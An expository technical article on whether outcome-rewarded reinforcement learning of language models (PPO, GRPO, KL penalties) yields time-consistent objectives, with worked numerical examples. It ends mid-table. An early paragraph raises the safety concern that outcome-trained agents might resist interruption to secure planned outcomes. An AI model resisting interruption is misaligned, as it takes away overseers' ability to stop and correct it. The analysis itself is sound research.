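# Time consistency in outcome-rewarded reinforcement learning of language models

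## What time consistency means and what usually breaks it

Time consistency is a property of objectives, the rules a decision-maker uses to rank plans that unfold over time. An objective is time-consistent if the plan it ranks best at the start still ranks best when the same rule is applied to the rest of the plan at any later point the plan reaches. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a familiar failure in which a worker sincerely plans to save for retirement but, whenever a chance to save comes up, prefers one more small indulgence first. The worker's ranking changes only because time has passed, since nothing unexpected has happened.

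The same question arises for language models trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat what earns rewards. In one standard setup, the model completes a whole answer or task and then receives a single score. Some writers on AI safety expect training on outcomes to produce agents that pursue one plan across a whole task. Such an agent may have a reason to resist interruption, because stopping halfway would prevent the outcome it planned for. Time consistency alone does not imply this resistance, since a consistent objective could also give full credit for stopping on request.

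*Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an essay on an online forum, gives part of the reasoning for this expectation. It describes a game in which a player has ten turns to change a number and scores points only for the final number. However the points are assigned, holding a given number on one turn is worth as much as the best number the player can reach on the next. This is a case of the Bellman equation, which sets a state's value equal to the immediate reward plus the value of what follows. If a system's choices don't fit any set of values that obeys this equation, the system is not maximising any score over final numbers. The essay acknowledges that the requirement has little content for goals that also score the steps along the way, because some goal of that kind fits any behaviour. A commenter objected that real agents mix the two kinds of goal, as when a person wants to be out of debt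 eventually and also wants to act honourably throughout.

### A preference reversal under hyperbolic discounting

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) imagined a person who plans consumption over a long period and may reconsider at any date. Strotz argued that the person will generally not keep to the plan, even if everything turns out as expected, because of discounting, the practice of giving later rewards less weight. A weight can depend on the calendar date (champagne is worth more on a birthday) or on how far away the reward is. Only the second kind of weight changes as the date approaches.

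Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a small numerical example. An agent can buy a gym membership (reward −1) or go home (0). After buying the membership, it can exercise (−16) and then enjoy the benefits (+30), or go home. The agent discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t), so the weights run 1, 1/2, 1/3. The right-hand column below repeats the sum with an exponential discount, which multiplies the weight by a constant factor, here 0.6, for each step of delay.

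| Plan and moment of judgement | Hyperbolic | Exponential, factor 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Buy, exercise, enjoy, judged at the start | −1 − 8 + 10 = +1 | −1 − 9.6 + 10.8 = +0.2 |
| Exercise, enjoy, judged after buying | −16 + 15 = −1 | −16 + 18 = +2 |
| Go home now, judged at either moment | 0 | 0 |

The hyperbolic agent buys the membership in order to exercise and then prefers to go home. Exercise is worthwhile only if a unit of enjoyment counts for at least 16/30, or about 0.53, of a unit of effort one step earlier. At the start, enjoyment has a weight of 1/3 and effort a weight of 1/2, a ratio of 0.67. After the purchase the weights are 1/2 and 1, so the ratio falls to 0.5 and the preference reverses. Under an exponential discount, the ratio between neighbouring steps always equals the discount factor. An agent with a factor of 0.5 would never plan to exercise, which is equally consistent.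 Strotz gives the example that, under a constant rate, 1957 and 1958 have the same relative importance in 1957 as they had in 1956, so the later decision confirms the earlier one.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended this to agents whose discounting changes with age. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent of age k gives to a reward at time t. They proved that the discounting is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a positive number α(k) such that d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for all t from k onwards. This condition is sufficient because multiplying every remaining weight by the same positive number doesn't change how the agent ranks plans. To see why it is necessary, suppose the agent is at first indifferent between one reward at an early date and another at a later date. If the ratio of the two weights has changed by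 age k, the agent will then prefer one of the rewards. Slightly increasing the other reward makes the agent prefer that one at first and then switch by age k.

If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, exponential discounting is the only rule that satisfies the theorem (no discounting is the case with factor 1). If the weights can also depend on the agent's age, other rules are consistent too. For example, an agent that counts every reward up to a fixed date and none after it is consistent, but one that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is not. Lattimore and Hutter give an example of an agent that looks two steps ahead and can collect a reward that grows with waiting, 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step and so on. It always plans to collect at the next step, so it ends up with nothing. The loss from inconsistency, measured from the start, is bounded by roughly the accumulated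 changes in the weights, so small departures such as rounding errors in a consistent discount do little harm.

### The general causes of failure

Discounting is the best-known cause of time inconsistency, but decision theorists and control theorists know of several others. *Here, there and everywhere* (Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo, 2026) discusses the first, second and fourth of the causes below.

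- Discount weights may depend on distance and fall at a rate that is not constant, as in the gym.
- The objective may not be linear in the probabilities of outcomes. An investor who wants a high average return and a low variance is the usual example: averages of later averages add up to the overall average, but, as *A Nash-Type Fictitious Game Framework to Time-Inconsistent Stochastic Control Problems* (2019) explains, no such rule holds for nonlinear terms, and the investor faces a different objective at each date.
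- The decision-maker may forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) includes the extreme case of a player who cannot tell whether it has been in the same situation before, and *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) separates judging a choice from before the game began from judging it from the player's current position.
- The objective may change along the way, for instance when an investor's dislike of risk depends on current wealth, or when success means beating a target that moves.
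- The available policies (a policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each situation) may be too few. If one set of parameters has to serve many situations, the best compromise depends on where the decision-maker starts, as Thomas, Jordan and colleagues (2019), in *Classical Policy Gradient*, observe; *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves a similar dependence for problems with a constraint on the expected total of a second quantity.

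### How rewards become updates

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one. The probabilities depend on the prefix, which is the prompt that sets the task plus everything generated or observed since. In reinforcement learning terms, the prefix is the state, the next token is the action and the model is the policy. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from the prompt to the final score. It may be a single response or several turns in which the model's outputs alternate with replies from tools or users.

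Outcome-rewarded training gives a single score when the episode ends, called a terminal reward, and zero task reward before that. The score may come from a program that checks an answer or from a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements. The return from a given point is the sum of rewards from there to the end, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes that γ is often 1 in this setting. When γ is 1, the return from any prefix of a finished response equals the final score. The next section derives consistency from this fact.

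Training algorithms weight each token's update by an advantage, which measures how much better the result was than a baseline. They use this instead of the raw score because a score of 0.7 may be excellent on a hard prompt and disappointing on an easy one. The two algorithms that matter most here differ in how they get the baseline.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a critic, a learned model that predicts the return from a prefix. In the simplest version, described in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction at the prefix before that token. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1. If the critic predicted 0.4 at some prefix, the next token's advantage is 0.6. If it predicted 0.9 at a later prefix, where success already looked likely, the next token's advantage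 is 0.1. PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated the response, so raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage raises the objective. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2, which limits how far one batch of responses can move the model.

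Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), uses no critic. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each response's reward and, in the original version, divides by the standard deviation. If one response in four is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, which, as *ProbePO* (2026) points out, does not show where in the response the difference arose. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), GRPO differs from PPO only in how it constructs the advantage. A common variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division by the standard deviation because dividing biases the gradient, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement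 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains.

Many recipes also subtract a KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty proportional to how far the trained model's output probabilities diverge from those of a reference policy. The reference policy is a frozen model, usually a copy from before reinforcement learning began. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, training can exploit flaws in the reward model and make the answers worse by human standards. Developers sometimes drop the penalty when a program checks correctness. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits it to encourage exploration and rewards correctness alone.

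### Objective, update and trained behaviour

Calling training time-consistent can mean three things. The first is that the objective, the quantity the recipe is meant to maximise, ranks continuations the same way from the prompt and from later prefixes. The second is that the update, the change the algorithm actually makes to the parameters, follows that objective. The third is that the trained model behaves consistently when someone uses it. Whether one is true does not settle whether the others are.

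In ordinary practice, the update does not always match the objective. Thomas and colleagues point out that the exact gradient of the usual discounted objective multiplies the update at step t by γ^t. Algorithms typically omit this factor because it hurts performance, so they do not maximise the stated objective. When γ = 1, the factor is 1 and this mismatch disappears. GRPO has a different mismatch. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) found that a token's probability often moves against the sign of its response's advantage, because the other responses in the batch also affect it.

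An agent can also behave more consistently than its objective would suggest. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead are inconsistent in principle, but this seems to cause serious problems only rarely, presumably because most games lack the reward structure that would expose the inconsistency. Conversely, a model trained on a consistent objective may still behave inconsistently if its training stopped early or if it faces prompts unlike those it trained on.

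### The restart test

A simple check, called the restart test here, is enough for the first of the three questions. It applies the same recipe with a prefix of the planned response as the prompt, and checks whether the recipe would choose the continuation already planned. The gym example fails this test just after the purchase. Anyone who applies the test has to state what the restarted run inherits, because a rule that counts from the prompt, such as a discount or a length limit, may start again from zero. For example, an agent with a fixed final date passes if it keeps that date after a restart, but may fail if every restart sets a new one.

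Ordinary PPO and GRPO sample from the prompt to the end, score the result and update, without ever restarting partway. A failed test therefore does not predict that the model will drop its plan halfway. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo distinguish three ways of acting on an inconsistent objective, and the gym example illustrates them. A precommitted agent chooses the best plan at the start and sticks to it, so it buys and exercises, for +1 as judged at the start. A naive agent replans at every step as if it would never replan again, so it buys and goes home, for −1. A sophisticated agent foresees the change of mind and goes home at once, for 0. Training that scores whole episodes from the prompt pushes the model towards the precommitted plan, provided the update follows the objective.

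*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) criticises several reinforcement-learning papers that use non-exponential discounting. Those papers compute policies that are optimal as judged at the start, but the agent would abandon them later. The criticism is right about an agent that optimises again at each step, but a network with fixed parameters does not optimise again merely by producing its next token.

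When time consistency fails, the best continuation of a given text under the training recipe depends on whether the model wrote the text during an episode or received it as a prompt. This becomes a practical problem when developers save unfinished episodes and train on them as new prompts, because training then pushes the same parameters towards two different continuations. The conflict could also appear in a model that has learned to reason about its own objective and replans partway through a task, though neither PPO nor GRPO requires a model to do that.

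## Writing the training run as a decision process

The restart test compares what a recipe would choose from the prompt with what it would choose from a later prefix. To apply it on paper, we need to specify what the model can choose at each point, what follows each choice and what earns reward. The usual way to do this is with a Markov decision process, a description of sequential choice in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines a token-level version for language models. The state is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the transition deterministically appends that token to the prefix. The only reward is the finished text's score, R, and the discount factor is one.

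An episode starts from a prompt in the training set. It ends when the model produces an end token or uses up its token budget (*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, 2025). The objective is the expected value of R.

These states form a tree, because each prefix contains every earlier token and so can be reached by only one path. In chess, by contrast, different orders of moves can produce the same position, and a player can return to an earlier one. The tree is too large to list, with ten billion branches after two steps for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but its structure makes the proof of consistency short.

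### Why the best plan stays best

Let V(h) be the expected final score when the text so far is h and the model follows a given plan from there. Since the return from any prefix equals the final score, V(h) is also the value of h, as *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) proves. If the score is 1 for success and 0 for failure, V(h) is the chance of success from h.

Now pick any number of tokens k and sort the plan's possible responses by their first k tokens, treating a response that has already ended as a group of its own. Averaging within each group and then across the groups gives

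V(prompt) = sum over all h of P(h) · V(h),

where P(h) is the chance that the plan reaches h. P(h) depends only on choices before h, and V(h) only on choices from h onwards.

A plan can be best from the prompt only if its continuation is best at every prefix it reaches with positive probability. Suppose instead that at one such prefix h, a different continuation would score higher by an amount g > 0. A new plan could use that continuation from h onwards and copy the old plan everywhere else. Because the prefixes form a tree, this edit changes neither P(h) nor any other term in the sum. The new plan would therefore score higher from the prompt by P(h) · g, so the old plan was not the best.

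The planned continuation passes the restart test because it already maximises V(h), which is what the recipe maximises when h is the prompt. A restarted run might choose a different, equally good continuation, but that doesn't count as a reversal. The grader must still score the whole transcript, including h. Training on many prompts doesn't change the result, since drawing a prompt only adds another branching at the root of the tree.

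The argument works for any R that is a fixed function of the finished transcript. R could reward a correct answer, a polite tone or stopping when the user asks. It could also add up points for individual steps, because the transcript contains all the steps. Points earned before h are the same for every continuation, so they don't affect how continuations from h are ranked. If the grader is random, R can be its average score for each transcript. Consistency therefore hardly limits what a developer can reward (Rafailov and colleagues even argue that every language model is optimal for some reward). A KL penalty depends on the model's own probabilities as well as on the text, so it needs a modified, or "soft", Bellman equation.

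### A tree with two tokens

Suppose a model writes two tokens, first A or B and then C or D. An unreliable automatic test passes the result with the probability in the table.

| First token | Then C | Then D | Best continuation | Average if the second token is random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

Solving backwards starts with the last token. C is the better choice after either first token, giving a pass probability of 0.9 after A and 0.6 after B, so the model should begin with A. Solving from the prompt means comparing whole responses: AC passes with probability 0.9, BC with 0.6, BD with 0.5 and AD with 0.2. AC is again the best response, and solving again after A still gives C. BC also has the best continuation after its first token but is not the best response, so the best continuation is necessary but not sufficient for an optimal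 response.

Early in training, a model does not yet follow the best plan. If it picks every token at random, A and B are both worth 0.55, and a small change in the probability of A has no effect on the success rate. Raising the probability of C after A increases the success rate seven times as much as raising it after B, because the gap between C and D is 0.7 after A and 0.1 after B. The first updates therefore mostly teach the model to write C after A. This makes A worth more than B, so later updates raise the probability of A.

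If the model started out writing C after A only one time in ten, A would be worth 0.27 and the updates would at first push the model towards B, even though the objective ranks AC highest throughout. This is because the update to the first token depends on how the current model continues from it, which may be far from the best continuation.

### Random replies from tools

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that this kind of process is sequential only in appearance. Appending a token is deterministic and the reward comes at the end, so writing a response amounts to picking one item from a very large set, which is a contextual bandit problem. This is a fair description of the objective for a single response. It also helps explain why consistency looks trivial there, since if the whole text is one choice, there is no later choice to compare it with. But the description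 no longer fits once a search engine or a code interpreter replies partway through, because the model can't choose its later outputs before it has seen the replies.

Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) formalize this harder case in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The state is the full history of outputs and observations. The probability of each new observation depends on the history and the latest output but not on the model's parameters, and the episode earns one undiscounted reward at the end. They also prove that the return is the same whether one treats each token or each whole turn as the action.

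The consistency proof needs only a small addition. P(h) is now the product of the model's probabilities for its own tokens and the environment's probabilities for its replies. Editing the plan from h onwards doesn't change the probabilities before h, so the edit still adds P(h) · g. When the environment acts next, the value of a prefix is the average of the values after each possible reply. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) notes that this average drops out only when transitions are deterministic.

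The tool may also have a hidden state, such as a database that the model never sees in full. The proof still holds, because it uses only the probability of each reply given the whole history. However, the history must include anything else that affects what can still happen. For example, Ren and colleagues include the remaining budget of turns or tokens.

When replies are random, a plan specifies what to do after each possible reply. Suppose an agent runs a search that returns useful results with probability 0.7 and an error with probability 0.3. After useful results, it succeeds with probability 0.8 if it answers and 0.75 if it searches again. After an error, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5. The best plan is to answer after useful results and search again after an error, which succeeds with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. An agent that searches again after an error is therefore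 still following its original plan. The best plan that ignores the reply is to search again every time, which succeeds with probability 0.675.

### Why the true success chance does not drift

As a model with fixed parameters writes a response, its true chance of success can jump after any token, but the expected change given the current prefix is zero. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The property follows from the averaging used in the proof, since the value of a prefix is the average of the values one token later, weighted by the model's own probabilities. In the two-token tree, the random model's chance of success is 0.55 at the prompt and still 0.55 after either first token. After A, the second token takes it to 0.9 or 0.2, which average 0.55.

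A single step in a response can greatly change the estimated chance of success. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated this chance by sampling many continuations from points within a response. In one mathematical solution, a false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the estimate by 0.992. In another, a correct counting step raised it by 0.430.

They explain these movements with Bayes' rule, treating each token as evidence about whether the response will succeed. A token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio of its probability among successful continuations to its probability among failed ones. In the tree, the random model follows A with C in about 82% of its successful continuations and 11% of its failed ones, a ratio of about 7.4. Writing C therefore raises the odds of success from about 1.2 (0.55 to 0.45) to 9, which is a probability of 0.9.

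*BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected squared changes in the success chance, from the prompt to the final score, add up to V(1 − V), where V is the success chance at the prompt. This total is never more than 1/4. For the random model it is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. The first token contributes nothing, the second contributes 0.0625, and the unreliable test's verdict contributes the remaining 0.185. The same result holds from any prefix, with V as the success chance there, so once success or failure is nearly certain, the expected squared changes over the remaining tokens are small.

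The property holds only for the true values of a fixed policy along its own responses. It can fail for values under the best plan when a worse policy writes the response. In the tree, the best achievable chance is 0.9 at the prompt, but after the random model's first token it is either 0.9 or 0.6, which average 0.75. A critic's predictions can also violate the property. At the false claim that lowered the value by 0.992, the critic that Wang and colleagues examined predicted a rise of 0.036.

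An agent can be time-consistent even if its valuation of a plan drifts. In the gym example, the exponential discounter's valuation of the plan rose predictably from 0.2 to 2 after the purchase, and the plan stayed best. Without a discount, a plan's value at the start is also the average of its later values.

### One advantage for every token

Without division by the standard deviation or the response's length, GRPO's shared advantage is R minus a baseline. Giving this advantage to every token produces an unbiased update, meaning that over many samples it averages to the exact gradient of expected reward. This holds even though a correct response may contain useless or harmful tokens, which receive the same advantage as the others.

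The absence of drift gives a short explanation. Start from the success chance at the prompt and add the change at every token, and the sum ends at R. So R minus the starting chance is the sum of all the changes in the response. Consider one token in the middle:

1. The changes before it had already happened, so they are the same whichever token the model picks.
2. The changes after it average to zero whichever token the model picks.
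3. What remains on average is the change that the token itself caused.

The first step also relies on the fact that subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the token doesn't change the average update. The update multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the token's log-probability, and that gradient averages to zero over the model's own choices because the probabilities always add up to one. A good baseline does make the updates less noisy. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, proves the resulting formula, in which the gradient of expected success is the sum, over all steps, of the expected product of the log-probability gradient and the change in success chance.

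In the two-token tree with the random model and a baseline of 0.55, a success gives both of its tokens an advantage of 0.45, and a failure gives both −0.55. Responses that start with A succeed 55% of the time, so A's average advantage is 0.55 × 0.45 − 0.45 × 0.55 = 0. The response AC succeeds 90% of the time, so the average advantage of C after A is 0.9 × 0.45 − 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.35. Each average equals the true change the token makes to the chance of success, even though both tokens get the same advantage in every response.

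*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) shows that some of this averaging happens within a single group. Suppose four responses are AC, AC, AD and BC, and only the first two pass. The mean reward is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The three copies of A receive an average advantage of 1/6, which equals the 2/3 success rate of responses starting with A minus the group mean of 0.5. Sullivan and Koller prove that this holds for any shared prefix when the algorithm makes one update per batch and weights all tokens equally. They also report that responses often share prefixes in real training.

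*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to tasks in which individual tokens have true rewards that nobody can observe. If the response's score equals the sum of those rewards, the whole-response score still gives an unbiased gradient, because the rewards before a token act as a baseline. Samineni and colleagues object that equal shares ignore the expected return from each point. Their objection holds for any single response but not for the average over responses. Equal shares do add noise, so a model may need many samples before A's undeserved credits and penalties cancel.

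GRPO's gradient estimate is not strictly unbiased, because its baseline is the mean reward of the whole group, including the response's own reward. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* shows that subtracting this mean is the same as subtracting the mean reward of the other responses and multiplying the result by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size. With four responses, the average update points in the right direction but is three quarters the size of the unbiased one, and a higher learning rate compensates for this.

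The responses must also come from the current model. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) lists sampling from an outdated policy among GRPO's sources of bias. It trains multi-turn, tool-using research agents on fresh samples, uses the mean reward of the other responses as the baseline, and proves that the resulting gradient is unbiased. Tool replies add no term to the gradient because their probabilities don't depend on the model's parameters.

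### What the proof takes for granted

Consistency follows from the definitions here in a few lines, but each line uses an assumption that a real training recipe may break.

The value at the prompt is a sum of P(h) · V(h) only if the objective is linear in the probabilities of outcomes, as expected reward is. If a developer also penalised the variance of the score, the benefit of an edit at h would depend on what happens in the other branches. Comparing the start with h also assumes that R is the same function at both.

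To edit the plan at h alone, the model must be able to distinguish h from every other prefix, so it must keep the full history. Some setting of the parameters must also produce the edited plan, and such a setting may not exist because all prefixes share the same weights.

The proof also does not constrain what the policy does after prefixes that the plan never reaches. In the two-token tree, a policy that writes A and then C scores 0.9 from the prompt even if it would have written D after B. Language models normally give every token some positive probability, so in practice such prefixes are rare rather than impossible, but their rarity makes the incentive to handle them well small. If the model starts with B once in a thousand responses, replacing D with C there raises the overall success rate by 0.0001.

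## Checking the KL penalty

The previous section's proof doesn't cover a KL penalty, which depends on the model's own probabilities as well as on the finished text. The penalised objective is still time-consistent, but several common ways of implementing the penalty, including the one in the original GRPO, produce updates that don't follow this objective.

### The best policy, from the prompt and from a prefix

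Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y to a given prompt, π_ref(y) the reference policy's probability for it, and β the weight of the penalty. The objective is

J = average of R(y) − β · average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

with both averages taken over the model's own responses. The second average is the KL divergence of the model from the reference. It is zero if the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise, though the log-ratio of a single response can have either sign.

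To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into J gives

J = β log Z − β · KL(π, π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on the model. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the unique optimum. This optimal policy is the reference policy with its responses reweighted by their rewards. Tang and Munos (2025) use the same fact in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* to measure how far a training run is from its optimum.

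Now suppose the model has already written a prefix h. The probability of any full response that starts with h is π_ref(h) times the probability of the rest given h. Conditioning π\* on h means dividing by the total probability of all responses that start with h. The factor π_ref(h)/Z appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves

π\*(rest given h) = π_ref(rest given h) · exp(R/β) / Z(h),

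where Z(h) is the sum of the numerator over all continuations. A training run with h as its prompt has exactly this optimum, so the objective passes the restart test. Besides the whole transcript, the restarted run must inherit the same β and the same reference.

The objective with the KL penalty has no ties between continuations, unlike the one without it. Its optimum also gives nonzero probability to every response that has nonzero probability under the reference model, so it can reach every prefix of those responses.

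### The soft Bellman equation

Let W(h) = β log Z(h). This is the highest penalised return that any policy can achieve from h, and its usual name is the soft value. Grouping the continuations in Z(h) by their next token a gives the soft Bellman equation,

W(h) = β log Σ π_ref(a given h) · exp(W(h, a)/β),

where the sum runs over all next tokens and W of a finished response is its score R. Rafailov and colleagues work with an equivalent form, as do Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization*. When β is very small, W(h) is close to the best value that any next token offers. When β is very large, it is close to the average under the reference. If a tool replies at random, W before the reply is the ordinary average of W after each possible reply, since the model can't reweight what the tool does.

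The optimal policy gives token a the probability π_ref(a given h) · exp((W(h, a) − W(h))/β). Each token's log-ratio, times β, therefore equals the change in soft value that the token causes. Adding these changes over a whole response gives an identity that Rafailov and colleagues derive:

β · (sum of log-ratios) = R − W(prompt).

In a two-token task with β = 0.1, the reference policy gives first tokens A and B equal probability. The second token either succeeds, for a reward of 1, or fails, for a reward of 0. Under the reference policy, the probability of success is 0.05 after A and 0.5 after B. For a success, exp(reward/β) is exp(1/0.1), or about 22,026.

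| | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.05 × 22,026 + 0.95 ≈ 1,102 | 0.5 × 22,026 + 0.5 ≈ 11,014 |
| Soft value, 0.1 × log Z | 0.701 | 0.931 |
| Success probability at the optimum | 0.9991 | 0.99995 |

The optimal policy chooses B with probability 11,014/(11,014 + 1,102), or about 91%. Success is nearly certain after either token, so the preference for B comes almost entirely from the penalty. The model has to raise a token's probability to almost 1 in both cases, but it starts from 0.05 after A and 0.5 after B, so the penalty is 0.30 after A and only 0.07 after B. A small β also almost removes failures and leaves successes in their original proportions, which gives the same figure. The reference policy's successful responses start with B ten times as often as with A, so B's share is 10/11, or about 91%.

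The identity holds for both successful responses. The soft value at the prompt is 0.871, so β times the summed log-ratios should be 0.129. The two tokens contribute 0.060 and 0.069 in the response that starts with B, and −0.170 and 0.299 in the one that starts with A. A later section uses departures from this identity to test trained models.

Under the optimal policy, the soft value rises on average from 0.871 at the prompt to 0.910 after the first token, whereas a plain chance of success would stay the same on average. The difference of 0.039 is the expected KL penalty on the first token, which the soft value no longer subtracts once that token has been generated. As in the gym example, this predictable rise doesn't change any ranking.

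### When each token pays only for itself

Developers put the KL penalty in either the reward or the loss. Reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO traditionally subtracts β times each token's log-ratio from the reward. GRPO instead adds a penalty term to the loss and differentiates that term at each token.

The two placements lead to different updates. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the weight that token i should have under the full objective, which is the usual advantage minus β times the sum of the log-ratios from token i to the end of the response. Earlier log-ratios drop out for the same reason that earlier rewards did in the last section, but later ones must stay, because token i affects which prefixes the model will reach and how much it will diverge there. A penalty in the reward includes these later log-ratios automatically, while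 a penalty in the loss leaves them out, even if every response comes from the current model. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (Wen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar point about PPO's entropy bonus, a loss term that rewards randomness only at the current step.

The local version can be pictured as a series of decision-makers, one per token. Each maximizes the expected final reward minus the penalty for its own divergence, and ignores the others' penalties. In the example, the second decision-maker faces the same problem as under the full objective, so it succeeds with probability 0.9991 after A and 0.99995 after B. The first compares only these two probabilities and ignores the extra penalty of 0.23 that the second incurs after A. Its odds of choosing B are therefore exp((0.99995 − 0.9991)/0.1), or about 1.008 to 1, so it chooses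 B about 50% of the time.

These decision-makers resemble the sophisticated agent in the gym example, because each takes the later choices as given and they don't share an objective. The first would want the second to succeed with certainty, however large the divergence, while the second also cares about its own penalty. The outcome still passes the restart test, because a run that starts from A with the same local penalty settles on the same 0.9991. The local penalty therefore fails on the second of the three questions, whether the update follows the stated objective, and restarting from a prefix would not reveal this.

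How much this matters depends on β. In the example, the local version scores 0.816 on the full objective, while the optimum scores 0.871. The shortfall is about 0.55β, or only about 0.0055 with β = 0.01, but a long response contains many such choices.

### Why an unbiased estimate can have a biased gradient

Computing the divergence of whole responses exactly would require a sum over every possible text, so training code estimates it from samples. The simplest estimator, k1, is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) of the sampled token. Another popular one, k3, is

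k3 = π_ref/π − 1 + log(π/π_ref).

The extra term π_ref/π − 1 averages to zero over the model's own samples, so k3 has the same average as k1. Also, k3 is never negative and usually varies less than k1.

An estimate of the KL divergence can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient. The divergence is an average over samples from the model, so changing the parameters changes both each sample's value and how often that sample occurs. Differentiating the estimate as a loss captures only the first effect, while using it as a reward captures only the second.

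Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and has moved from the reference's 50:50 to 90:10. For the common token, k1 is 0.59 and k3 is 0.14. For the rare token, k1 is −1.61 and k3 is 2.39. Weighted 90:10, both average 0.368, the true divergence. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the four combinations of estimator and placement on language models. The table lists their results alongside the slope of the penalty in this example with respect to the common token's raw score (logit). A positive slope means training pulls the model back towards 50:50.

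| Estimator and placement | Slope in the example | Training in Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.198, the exact value | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Unstable in some runs |
| k3 in the loss | 0.400 | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.202 | Complete or partial collapse |

With k1 in the loss, the penalty's average gradient is zero, because the gradient of a log-probability averages to zero over the model's own samples. The penalty then adds noise without pulling the model toward the reference. With k3 in the loss, the average gradient is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref, π), which averages over the reference's samples instead of the model's. Tang and Munos point out that this pull is an accident, because multiplying the extra term in k3 by any number leaves the average estimate unchanged but multiplies the pull by that number.

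With k3 in the reward, the slope has the wrong sign. The penalty is 2.39 for the rare token and 0.14 for the common one, so training makes the rare token rarer and pushes the model away from the reference. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapses to high bias and variance, and this example shows how harmful the bias can be. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss captures both effects, and the slopes add up to the correct 0.198.

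The direction of the divergence matters little while the model stays close to the reference. When the model's probabilities are 60:40 instead of 90:10, the exact slope is 0.097 and k3 in the loss gives 0.100. Tang and Munos found the same pattern in language models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems, keeping it close to the reference, and k3 in the loss gave about the same trade-off between reward and divergence as a correct token-level gradient. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. These two models start far apart, and k3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence between them. A correct gradient for each token's own divergence did reduce it, and a gradient that also included later tokens reduced it faster.

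### Three answers to the same example

In the two-token task, k3 in the loss combines both errors, since it uses the reversed divergence and ignores later costs. Under the reversed divergence, as Tang and Munos note, the best probability for an option worth Q is β · π_ref/(λ − Q), where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Working backwards takes three steps:

1. After A, success is worth 1 and failure 0, so 0.005/(λ − 1) + 0.095/λ = 1. This gives λ ≈ 1.0055 and a success probability of 0.906.
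2. After B, 0.05/(λ − 1) + 0.05/λ = 1, so λ ≈ 1.0525 and the success probability is 0.952.
3. At the first token, A is worth 0.906 and B is worth 0.952. Solving 0.05/(λ − 0.906) + 0.05/(λ − 0.952) = 1 gives λ ≈ 1.034 and a probability of about 0.61 for B.

| Update | Success after A | Success after B | Probability of B | Score on the full objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
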